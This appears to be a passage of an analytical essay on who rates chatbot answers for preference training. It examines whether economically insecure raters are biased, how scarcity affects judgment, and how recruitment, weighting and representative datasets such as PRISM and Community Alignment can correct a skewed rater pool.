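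The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful, because PluriHarms includes both mild and serious requests by design, and a careful person's ratings should vary within a theme. Someone who rates every question about crime as harmful will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a question about gun laws from a request for an illegal gun. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale.

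A simpler test gives better evidence that people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that were essentially the same but worded differently. In about one case in six, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One participant rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The American raters on Prolific had little to fear from a wrong answer, so insecurity can't be the main cause of their inconsistency. Neither income nor education predicted who was inconsistent, which counts against the idea that poorer raters are simply less reliable. But comparing Americans on Prolific by income is a poor substitute for comparing people in secure jobs with people whose accounts a platform can close overnight.

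The results suggest a problem with banning workers who change their answers. If consistent raters also tend to be stricter, as they were in PluriHarms, a ban will make the remaining pool stricter. It also can't identify candid workers, because someone who always gives the answer the client expects will pass every consistency test.

### Secure people conform too

Secure employment wouldn't stop raters from giving careless or agreeable answers. Survey researchers have long known that people give such answers even when their income isn't at stake. Eckman and colleagues describe respondents who pick the first reasonable option, say yes whatever the question, or learn to say no because a yes brings more questions. Labelers who see a suggested label also tend to trust it and miss its errors.

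The design of a task can change answers as well. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues review, researchers randomly assigned people to label hate speech and offensive language on one screen or on two. Those who used two screens found more of both. Someone comparing a Kenyan firm with an American platform could easily mistake such an effect for an effect of nationality or insecure work, because the two would probably use different screens, instructions and time limits.

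The InstructGPT project is another reason for caution. Most contractors who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that their pay was fair, and none of the published results suggests that the contractors were afraid to disagree. But fairly paid work can still end without notice, and this small project probably had little in common with the platforms Posada studied.

Annotation work is insecure in rich countries too. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes a Meta project at the annotation company Mercor that employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Mercor ended it unexpectedly, then offered workers a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 70% of the American respondents said they earned more on the platform than they could elsewhere, so they too risked losing income if they lost the work. A developer that moved its rating back to the United States would not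 necessarily get more candid answers.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these studies separates the effect of insecure work from the effects of nationality and task design. To do that, a researcher could recruit raters in Kenya and the United States and give them all the same questions, on topics people disagree about, with the same instructions, screens and time limits. Everyone would first answer some of the questions anonymously, with guaranteed pay, to show what they think when nothing is at stake.

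The researcher would then randomly divide the raters within each country. Half would receive a three-month contract that guaranteed their pay and could not be ended because of their answers. The other half would keep ordinary platform terms, under which they are paid only for approved work and risk suspension. Average hourly earnings would have to be the same in both groups, or the experiment could not separate the effect of secure pay from the effect of higher pay.

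For each question, the researcher should also tell some raters, chosen at random, that the client tends to prefer answer A and tell the others that it tends to prefer B. Suppose that 60% of raters choose A when answering anonymously, but that when told the client prefers B, only 55% of secure raters and 35% of insecure ones do. The five-point drop would show ordinary deference, and the further 20 points among insecure raters would be the effect of insecurity. If that further drop were about the same in both countries, nationality would not explain it.

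A university ethics board might object to making people's work insecure for research. The researcher could instead start with workers who already have insecure terms and give a random half of them the better contract. Recording how much of each household's income comes from the platform would also help, because the candor example implies that answers would change most among the workers who depend most on that income.

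## Whether economic insecurity is a bias or a point of view

Even if a developer guaranteed raters' pay and could not end their contracts over their answers, raters who had been short of money might still judge some things differently from people on a steady salary, because living with an uncertain income affects what people know and worry about.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to report an employer for unpaid overtime, and a rater compares two answers. One urges the user to file a complaint at once. The other warns that the user could lose the job by complaining and suggests finding another one first. A rater who has lost work without explanation may sincerely prefer the second answer. Whether that preference is a bias depends partly on how "bias" is defined.

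### Three meanings of bias

In one sense, a judgment is biased if it departs from the truth in a consistent direction. If the rater believes employers fire nearly everyone who complains, and in the user's country they fire one in ten, her experience has misled her. But whether the user should complain also depends on how much risk a person should take to recover money they are owed, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about that. Someone who thinks there is a correct answer has to argue for it, because the rater's income doesn't show that she is wrong.

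Statisticians use "bias" differently. They call a pool of raters biased if its judgments differ from those of a stated reference population. If 64% of the pool prefers the warning and 58% of the reference population does, the pool has a bias of 6 points, even if every rater was honest and well informed.

Lawyers usually use "bias" in another sense, to mean a judgment distorted by personal interest, which is why a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case. Once the rater's pay no longer depends on her choice, she gains nothing from what a stranger does about overtime. She would have an interest if the user asked whether platforms should have to pay for rejected work. She could still be right, since an interest is a reason to check a judgment but doesn't make it false.

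### Compared with the rest of the world

If raters are compared with humanity as a whole, a pool made up entirely of people with secure salaries is unusual. Critics who object that raters are short of money may be assuming that most people aren't. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* (Huang and Zhu, 2026) cites figures showing that 8.4% of the world's population lived in extreme poverty at the end of 2022. Many more people live above that very low threshold on small or irregular incomes. More than half of the world's workers have informal jobs, which usually come without a contract or sick pay.

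An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 60% of the world's adults have insecure incomes, compared with 80% of an offshore pool and 10% of a developer's staff, and that 70% of people with insecure incomes and 40% of everyone else prefer the cautious answer about overtime. Then 58% of the world's adults prefer that answer, compared with 64% of the offshore pool (6 points higher) and 43% of the staff (15 points lower).

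But for a product sold in a country where only a quarter of adults have insecure incomes, the target would be about 48%, and the staff would be much closer to it than the offshore raters.

The example also assumes that insecure raters judge like other insecure people, which may be wrong. An engineer in Caracas who took up data work when the economy collapsed may still think like an engineer. People in extreme poverty are probably almost absent from both offshore pools and laboratories, so a developer can learn little from either group about how the very poor would judge.

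### What scarcity does to judgment

Some psychologists have argued that being short of money impairs thinking. If so, financially insecure raters would be biased in the sense of departing from the truth. The best-known evidence comes from a 2012 paper by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, who made people temporarily "rich" or "poor" in games. In one game, rich players had 150 shots at targets and poor players had 30. The poor players aimed for longer and scored more per shot, but they borrowed more shots at ruinous interest. The researchers concluded that scarcity makes people focus on the immediate problem and neglect other things, an effect called tunneling.

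Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, in *An exercise in self-replication*, repeated all five of their experiments with much larger samples, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Of the 13 original analyses, nine held up, two gave much weaker results and two failed. One failure concerned mental fatigue. Poor players had originally done worse than rich ones on a later test of concentration, but in the repetition they did slightly better.

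The results that held up may not show tunneling either. Tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, point out that poor players had only three shots on each level, so they fired at a full set of targets, while rich players kept shooting at the few that remained. On the first three shots, the two groups scored about the same. On 45% of levels, poor players also ran out of shots and had to decide whether to borrow, compared with 2% for rich players. The rules of the game could therefore produce the whole pattern without any change in how people think. Similarly, an observer could attribute raters' behavior to how they think when it results from having few options.

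The wider research has a mixed record. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies from papers that cited the 2012 work. Just four replicated, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *An Empirical Audit*, which also notes that the team repeated only online studies. A published reply, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023), disputed the audit.

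Stronger evidence comes from a field experiment on piece-rate work, which pays much as platform work does. Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, employed 408 poor men in rural Odisha, India, to stitch leaves into disposable plates for two weeks. Most were worried about money, and on a typical day about half worried about it while working. Some were paid their earnings to date four days before the end, while the others had to wait. Total pay and the rate per plate were the same for both groups.

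The men with cash in hand paid off debts and bought household goods, often on the same day. Their output then rose by about 7% relative to the others. They also seemed to make fewer careless mistakes, such as stitches they had to remove, though this was clear only among the poorer workers. A higher piece rate, by contrast, raised output without improving attention. Kaur and colleagues mention an earlier study of low-income Americans that found no difference in thinking before and after payday, so the effect may depend on how severe the money worries are.

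If the finding carries over to rating, paying raters promptly might reduce errors such as overlooking a false statement. That improvement would not show that the raters' values had been mistaken. Making leaf plates involves no moral judgment, and few experiments have studied tasks that come closer to it. In *When resources run short*, people with less money to spend were less willing to punish someone for wrongdoing. Most of them were students, and they may simply have been saving their money, since punishing cost them some of it.

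Research on attitudes to risk and delay doesn't point to a single "poor person's judgment" either. Huang and Zhu conclude from earlier work that people short of money fairly consistently prefer a smaller sum now to a larger one later, but that some are more cautious about risk and others less. Preferring money now needn't be an error, since it may be the right choice for someone with an expensive debt. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* reports that thinking about financial difficulties lowered reasoning scores in a moderately poor region of China but not in a poorer one.

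Scarcity may even make some judgments more consistent. People often value the same saving differently depending on irrelevant details, such as the full price of the item. Shah and colleagues found in 2015 that people under scarcity were less affected by such details, and *Scarcity Frames Value*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records a successful repetition.

### Dependence as a reason for exclusion

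The idea that poor people's judgments are not really their own is much older than this research. In *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, the English jurist Blackstone (1765) held that every free agent should be to some extent "his own governor", yet he defended the rule that only men with enough property could vote. He thought that very poor men had "no will of their own" and would give or sell their votes to whoever had power over them. He argued that this would let a rich man control many votes, so excluding the rich man's dependents would make the remaining voters more equal.

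Blackstone also conceded that if poor men could be expected to vote freely, every member of the community should have a vote, however poor. He objected to the influence of the rich on the poor, not to what poor people would choose if left alone. The property rule was a crude way to measure that influence, since a wealthy manufacturer who owned no land might have no vote while a small landowner with heavy debts had one.

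Immanuel Kant drew a similar line in the 1790s. Active citizens could vote, while passive citizens, including servants, apprentices, private tutors and all women, had the protection of the law but no say in making it. Davies (2023), in *Kant on Civil Self-Sufficiency*, argues that Kant considered people passive if their survival depended on the direction of another private person, regardless of their wealth. A wigmaker was active because he could sell the wig to someone else if the customer refused it, whereas a barber was passive because he could work only when a customer let him.

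A platform rater looks more like the barber, because nobody else will buy a label that the client rejects. But so does a well-paid engineer at an AI company, who also earns a living under a private employer's direction. Davies accepts that even a professional basketball player would fail Kant's test on his reading. The test therefore can't justify ignoring raters in Nairobi while trusting the employees in San Francisco who write the raters' instructions.

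Kant never explained why people who depend on others should be denied the vote. One possible reason is that they can't vote independently. The French political theorist Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès held this view, which implies that a servant's vote gives the master a second vote. Raters who guess what the client wants would likewise be giving the client a second vote.

Davies thinks this explanation fits Kant's examples badly. A tutor may know more than the householder who employs him, and a traveling blacksmith has many customers, who may disagree with one another. He prefers the explanation that Kant feared corruption, meaning that dependent people would vote in their own or their employer's private interest. But he doesn't think this justifies denying them all a vote, because independent people can be just as self-interested.

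### A secret ballot for raters

If employers can punish people for how they vote, a government can make the ballot secret instead of denying those people the vote. Davies notes that Kant could have recommended a closed ballot if his concern was social pressure. Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, which made it much harder for a landlord to check how a tenant had voted. By Blackstone's reasoning, a secret ballot removes much of the case for a property qualification.

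Raters have no obvious equivalent of the secret ballot. A platform links every answer to an account so that it can pay the worker and check the work, and a rater may give thousands of answers where a voter gives one. One partial solution, used in surveys on embarrassing subjects, is to change some answers at random. Suppose a computer reverses each rater's choice with a probability of one quarter and doesn't reveal which choices it reversed. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the client will see A chosen 55% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). Because the client knows the rate of reversal, it can work back to 60%, but it can't be sure what any one rater chose on any one question.

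This protection costs money, since the client would need about four times as many answers for the same precision. It also weakens with repetition, because after a few hundred answers a client could still work out that a particular rater usually disagrees with it. It would be more practical for an independent body to pay the raters, hold their names, and give the client only totals for each question.

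Secrecy would also protect careless raters, so the developer would need another way to find them. It could test each rater on factual questions, such as whether an answer contains a wrong date, and avoid testing them on values as far as possible. Raters would then have a reason to be careful but little reason to copy the client's opinions.

A secret ballot stops other people from pressuring voters, but voters can still favor their own interests. Democracies accept this partly because everyone else can do the same.

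### Interests on both sides

Income gives people a direct interest in some political questions. In a simple textbook model, the government taxes everyone at the same rate, t, and shares the money equally. A person with income y gains t × (m − y), where m is the average income. If the tax rate is 20% and the average income is $1,000 a month, someone who earns $300 gains $140 a month and someone who earns $10,000 loses $1,800.

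If people thought only of themselves, everyone with a below-average income would support this tax and everyone with an above-average income would oppose it. Surveys tend to find more support for redistribution among people with lower incomes, but many people's views don't match their current financial interests. Some poor people expect to become rich or think the rich deserve what they have, and some rich people think they should pay more.

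A critic could therefore suspect insecure raters of rewarding answers that favor redistribution. But by the same formula, a highly paid person who writes the rating instructions also has a stake, and in this example it is about 13 times as large as a rater's. A critic who thinks a stake is enough to discredit the ratings would have to discredit the instructions too.

Davies raises the same problem for Kant when he asks why the head of a company should be less inclined than an employee to act in the company's interest. People who write instructions at an AI developer are paid by it and may own shares in it, so they gain when its product sells. This gives them an interest in how a chatbot discusses AI regulation, copyright or a competitor's product, and in whether it encourages people to keep talking to it. That interest doesn't prove that their instructions are self-serving, just as a low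 income doesn't prove that a rater's choices are.

Davies considers a more limited rule that lets dependent people take part unless the decision affects their employer. A developer could apply this rule to everyone involved, so that raters would not judge answers about pay on platforms and the company's staff would not write the instructions for answers about AI regulation. Excluding the staff would probably matter more, because one instruction can apply to thousands of comparisons.

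The rule has a serious drawback because the people with an interest in a question often know the most about it. Excluding raters from questions about platform work would leave those questions to people who have never had a task rejected. Zhang and Lu argue almost the opposite in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, saying that people who bear more of the risks of AI, such as content moderators, should have more say in shaping it.

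### Standpoint theory

In philosophy, standpoint theory holds that disadvantaged people can see what others miss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel and to Marxists who argued that workers had a better starting point for understanding capitalism than owners did. Feminist philosophers later applied it to women and other groups. Part of the argument is that people in a weak position may need to understand the world of those with more power as well as their own. A rater in Manila, for example, has to learn what an American client finds rude as well as what her neighbors do, while the client can manage without knowing what her neighbors think.

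Most standpoint theorists do not claim that being poor makes a person right. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, rejects the view that marginalized people automatically know better, partly because it can't explain why some of them accept the ideas that oppress them. The philosopher Briana Toole separates two claims. One is that a marginalized position gives people some advantages in knowledge, such as evidence that others rarely see. The other is that a standpoint produces better knowledge but has to be achieved, typically by comparing experiences and working out their causes.

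A woman who rates answers alone at home may know a great deal about unstable work without having discussed why it is unstable. Hiring her gives the developer access to her experience, but not to conclusions she and other workers might reach together. The developer learns little about either if she is only asked to choose the better of two answers.

Critics object that someone has to decide who has achieved a standpoint, and that academics may recognize only people who agree with them. One proposed solution defines a group's standpoint as whatever most of its members would vote for. This would be easier to measure among raters, but a majority may have taken its opinions from employers or the press without examining them. Tilton and Toole are concerned that people who habitually defer to the marginalized exaggerate the differences between groups and avoid thinking for themselves. A developer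 could defer this way by treating one Kenyan rater's choice as settling what poor people think.

Jeong (2024) separates two arguments: that people from different backgrounds bring different ideas to science, and that subordination makes people better at inquiry. The paper finds the second ambiguous. The first requires only that people differ, so a developer can use it to justify hiring economically insecure raters without relying on standpoint theory. For raters, the second argument is most plausible on subjects that insecure people know well, such as debt, bad employers and what happens when an automated system locks someone out. It gives no reason to expect better judgments about medicine or poetry.

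### Ethics from below

Posada, in *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below*, makes a related argument, drawing on his conversations with Venezuelan platform workers. One of them, Melba, started work at four in the morning to supplement a pension that inflation had reduced to about a dollar a month. Posada argues that data are never neutral, so developers can't make them neutral by removing workers' judgment, though they often fear that "worker subjectivity" will bias their data. He wants developers to respect workers' rights and include workers' views of the systems they help to build, instead of relying on ethical principles written mainly in rich countries.

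In his best example, workers had to label the objects in photographs taken inside people's homes, apparently from the floor. Some of the photographs showed people undressed. A worker called Roberto doubted that the owners had agreed to this, but he didn't ask because he thought the platform could expel him for anything. On the platform's forum, other workers wondered what the pictures were for and whether the people in them knew that strangers would see them. A moderator told them not to discuss the project in public. Another platform's introduction for workers advised anyone given a task that seemed illegal to "drop your morals at the door", though it let them give up a task that made them truly uncomfortable.

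These workers noticed a possible breach of privacy because they saw the pictures in their job, and they had begun to work out together what was wrong when the moderator stepped in. This is close to what standpoint theorists mean by achieving a standpoint. Their insight didn't come from their low income, though that income helps explain why Roberto kept quiet.

Posada's argument that data are never neutral is more convincing for tasks that involve value judgments than for tasks like outlining pedestrians. His examples concern how companies collect data and treat workers. They give developers a good reason to let raters question a task and report problems, but they don't show that these workers would choose better answers to a stranger's question about marriage or religion.

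## Whether recruitment or weighting can correct the skew

A developer may accept that young graduates who are short of money have a legitimate point of view and still not want that view to dominate. The developer can recruit different people or give more weight to the judgments of some of its current raters.

### Hiring workers and recruiting a sample

A company that hires for labor wants people who follow instructions, work quickly and stay. It has little reason to stop a good worker from doing more, so a few people may supply most of the data, as happened at Anthropic. Someone who recruits for representation starts from a reference population, looks for a group of people that matches it and limits how much each person contributes.

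Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tried the second approach in late 2023, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to complete a survey about themselves and then hold about six conversations each with chatbots, rating the answers as they liked. Two had to be about the participant's values and two about something controversial.

The participants were born in 75 countries, but almost half lived in the United States or Britain, where the researchers wanted samples that matched the census. None lived in Kenya, India, the Philippines or Venezuela. The researchers used Prolific to look for fluent English speakers who still lived where they were born. All 6,584 of Prolific's eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, which would have excluded many microworkers who use phones.

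This pool was less educated than the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, with 59% holding a degree compared with 89%. It was also older, with 7% of participants aged 65 or over. But only about 3% had left school before finishing secondary education, and only 31 of the 1,500 were Muslim. Four had been born in Bangladesh, and four of the handful of InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality were Bangladeshi, so by that measure hiring annotators reached South Asia better than this attempt to recruit a representative pool.

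The choice of participants affected which chatbots ranked highest. One small model, Mistral 7B, ranked seven places higher among people born in Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among people born in Asia. But PRISM had only 118 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia. Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people produced noisy rankings, so chance may explain part of these shifts.

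Another test measured how much everyone else would like the model that a small group chose as its favorite. The model chosen by 100 American men suited the American sample less well than the one chosen by 100 people from the whole sample. A group of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the sample as a whole than a representative group did, but worse for everyone who wasn't white. A developer that checked only average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-white group.

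Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants had no power to change any deployed model. The dataset's license also bars commercial use of the chatbots' answers, which makes PRISM awkward to use as training data for a product.

### Meta's recruitment targets

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had a larger budget and a vendor that tried to recruit to their specifications. Most of the team worked at Meta. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The vendor paid participants $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

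Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these annotators were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. The team checked whether they were paying attention by occasionally showing them four answers, only one of which related to the prompt. A careful person can pass that test whatever their religious or political views.

The targets described each country's users of generative AI. The vendor could usually invite people who matched the targets, but many of those people didn't complete the work.

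| Country | Annotators | Men | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or over | Completed post-secondary education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 56% | 51% | 8% | 74% |
| France | 505 | 50% | 45% | 8% | 77% |
| India | 1,192 | 69% | 74% | 4% | 82% |
| Italy | 531 | 56% | 48% | 9% | 75% |
| United States | 672 | 55% | 42% | 12% | 77% |

These figures include a second round of recruitment aimed at groups the first had missed. Older annotators struggled with the software, and some needed help over a video call. Zhang and colleagues then selected 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the targets. They had meant to balance education too, but gave up. They say this was because crowdworkers are generally highly educated and because they required basic English, so that annotators could read the instructions and explain their choices. Annotators earned at least $28 an hour, so low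 pay can't be the main reason so few people with little schooling took part.

How skewed the Indian group's ages look depends on the reference population. In the original group, 74% of people were under 35. In the balanced group, the share was 67%, within five points of the target for Indian users of generative AI. The original group was therefore only slightly too young to represent those users, though it would be far too young to represent all Indian adults.

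Zhang and colleagues commissioned a separate survey of 15,000 people, this time matched to each country's adults on education and region as well as age and gender. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations, in a language of their own country. The answers varied along two dimensions, from religion and tradition to secular values and from security to self-expression. People within each country differed widely, but the researchers found no significant variation between countries on either dimension.

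This finding counts against the view that more countries mean more kinds of judgment. For ordinary requests, a representative sample of one country might capture most of the variety. But the survey included no African country, and it doesn't overturn the national differences in judgments of offensive comments, which are much more sensitive material.

### The answers raters see

Better recruitment achieves little if the answers raters compare don't differ in ways they would disagree about. For example, a devout rater who wants a chatbot to offer a grieving user religious comfort can't express that preference if all four candidate answers are secular.

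Zhang and colleagues found that when models wrote four answers independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When a model wrote all four together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

They then used prompts from PRISM to test how much this mattered for training. A version of GPT-4o stood in for a rater who always favored one kind of value, such as tradition. Training a Llama model on choices between ordinary answers hardly moved it toward that value. When the model was trained on choices between the more varied answers, it beat the original about 70 to 90% of the time. Human raters are far less consistent, so ordinary answers would probably teach a model even less about a real minority's values.

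Meta released Community Alignment for anyone to use. Zhang and colleagues present it as a resource for research, not as the training data for a particular product.

### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project with a clearer route into deployed models. The company gave about 1,000 people in 19 countries between five and 20 prompts each, on which reasonable people might disagree, and asked them to rank four answers to each prompt. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in Kenya, India, Mexico and South Africa. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

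OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its published Model Spec. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because the model had learned from data about human preferences, so participants may partly have been agreeing with earlier raters.

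Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company uses the Model Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so an adopted change can influence deployed models. But the participants' influence is indirect, because they never saw the final proposals and OpenAI's staff made the final decisions.

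The project also looked for preferences that the crowd shared, and OpenAI left disagreements among participants for future research. If Kenyans had wanted stricter rules on sexual content and Dutch participants looser ones, this method would have given OpenAI little reason to change anything. The method could correct a rule that people nearly everywhere disliked, but it was poorly suited to bringing in judgments that differ between countries.

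### What weighting can do

Weighting changes how much each person's judgment counts without changing who is in the pool. Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters are graduates, but graduates are only 10% of the reference population. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool, the inverse of its representation ratio. Graduates get a weight of about 0.11 (0.10/0.90) and non-graduates a weight of 9 (0.90/0.10). A developer can apply the weights by multiplying the reward model's penalty for each comparison by the weight of the person who made it, so that one non-graduate's choice counts as much as 81 graduates' choices.

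If 70% of the graduates and 40% of the non-graduates prefer answer A, then 67% of the unweighted pool prefers it. Weighting lowers that share to 43%, so the majority now favors the other answer.

The correction makes the result much less precise. Statisticians estimate the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

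Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 8,111, with nearly all of that second total coming from the 100 non-graduates. The effective sample is 1,000,000/8,111, or about 123 people. For a preference near 50%, the usual margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 9. The sample's proportions are close to those in OpenAI's InstructGPT survey. A pool of 40 contractors with the same proportions would have an effective sample of about five.

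Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample. Kirk and colleagues had this problem when they tried to make PRISM's American and British samples match the census more closely. They wanted 300 people from each country but had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. They got 230 Americans and 243 Britons, and some groups' shares were still about seven percentage points off.

Weighting also cannot make the few non-graduates in a pool typical of the rest. All 100 in the example found the platform, had a suitable device and read enough English to do the task. If only 25% of all non-graduates prefer answer A, the true figure for the population is about 30%, but the weighted figure is still 43%. Weighting has removed roughly two thirds of the original error, but a developer that trusted the weighted figure would not know that an error of about 13 percentage points remained.

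A developer also has to record the traits that affect how people label. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. This person may be keener than most to label photographs of parking violations, and may also see violations where others don't. Weighting by age and education wouldn't correct for that. Concern for other people's welfare predicted ratings of offensive comments better than most demographic traits did, but developers rarely record it. Some workers also give false answers about their age or education, so weights based on those answers would be applied to the wrong people.

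OpenAI could not have weighted the InstructGPT data in any case, because its demographic survey was anonymous and incomplete.

### Legal and practical obstacles

The simplest remedy would be to hire fewer graduates and more people without degrees. OpenAI considered this legally impossible for InstructGPT and chose its contractors by their anonymized test results. Ouyang and colleagues don't say which law prevented it, but many countries forbid employers to choose workers by sex, ethnicity or religion.

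Survey companies routinely set quotas for respondents. Prolific used them to supply PRISM's American and British participants, and Meta gave its vendor demographic targets. Quotas may therefore be legally easier to set when raters are study participants rather than staff, although this probably depends on the country and the contract. But a PRISM participant earned about £10 for 70 minutes and was then finished, whereas someone hired as staff might have months of income. A developer that wants many people to contribute a little each can't also offer all of them a steady job.

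Without setting quotas, a developer could make its software work on phones, translate the instructions, drop degree requirements unrelated to the task, and cap the number of judgments it takes from one person. Eckman and colleagues doubt that wider recruitment will be enough, because many people have no interest in labeling data for AI. They also suggest training labelers to judge more uniformly, but that would defeat the purpose if the developer wants different judgments.

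Many developers may never try to correct the skew. Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023), in *A Hunt for the Snark*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44, and found that they rarely planned for diversity among annotators, partly because they could see little of how vendors hired. A team that buys labels from an outsourcing firm may not know what share of its raters are graduates, let alone be able to change it.

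### Recruiting in poor communities

Some organizations already hire people whom the usual platforms miss. Karya, an Indian nonprofit, offers data work on phones to people in rural areas, and is best known for paying them to read sentences aloud in languages such as Kannada. The recordings help software understand how people there speak, but they contain almost nothing about what those people consider rude or unfair, because the client chooses the sentences.

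Karya's workers also compared chatbot answers in Indian languages for *Pariksha* (2024), a Microsoft-led study. That is much closer to the work that shapes a chatbot's values, but the study was meant to evaluate existing models, and much of the judging was about accuracy and language quality.

The outsourcing industry calls the deliberate hiring of disadvantaged people "impact sourcing." Miceli and colleagues had this practice in mind when they studied image-labeling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. The companies' clients chose the categories, even for ethnicity.

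Sama also built its reputation on hiring people from poor communities, and its Kenyan employees classified violent and abusive text for OpenAI. So these firms do sometimes handle tasks that involve value judgments, though it is unclear how often. Most of the people Sambasivan and Prabhat interviewed did work for the car industry, but they attribute this to limited time and access, so it is a poor guide to Indian annotation as a whole.

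A developer that wants broader judgments gains much more from hiring villagers to compare answers in their own language, with instructions that leave them something to decide, than from hiring them to outline cars in images, where the main benefit is the wage they earn.

### Raters who reflect on their own position

Age, education and nationality are crude guides to why a person judged as they did. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked participants directly. They recruited 30 people through Prolific to rate the fairness of two short texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for beauty products. Participants then highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with parts of their own identity, such as gender or class, and explained the connection. The researchers interviewed five of them afterward.

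The method, called reflexive annotating, recorded annotators' reasons and doubts, which a form asking only for demographic details such as gender and ethnicity would miss. A man who had never experienced discrimination in hiring said he could imagine how it felt. One woman at first rated a job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke the language perfectly.

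The tags weren't always reliable. The same woman criticized the beauty advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage with her gender. Some participants wrote almost nothing, perhaps because the exercise was tiring or too personal. Others found it upsetting to recall childhood experiences or felt guilty about their advantages. Such questions could be even harder for workers who fear that a client will hold their answers against them.

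Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group, so their results can't separate the effect of reflecting on identity from the effect of reading the text a second time. Asking people which part of their identity shaped an answer may also encourage them to find one. The pool had familiar gaps too. It included only one Asian participant, and the researchers excluded two people because they had answered in a language other than English.

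Participants took 32 minutes on average, including the introductory exercises, and earned £9 an hour, or about £2.40 a text. At that rate, one reflection on each of the 33,000 prompts that OpenAI's contractors ranked for InstructGPT would cost nearly £80,000. Collecting reflections only on the roughly 7% of prompts with sensitive content would cost about £5,500. The developer would still need a way to use the reflections, since an ordinary reward model learns only from which answer a rater chose.
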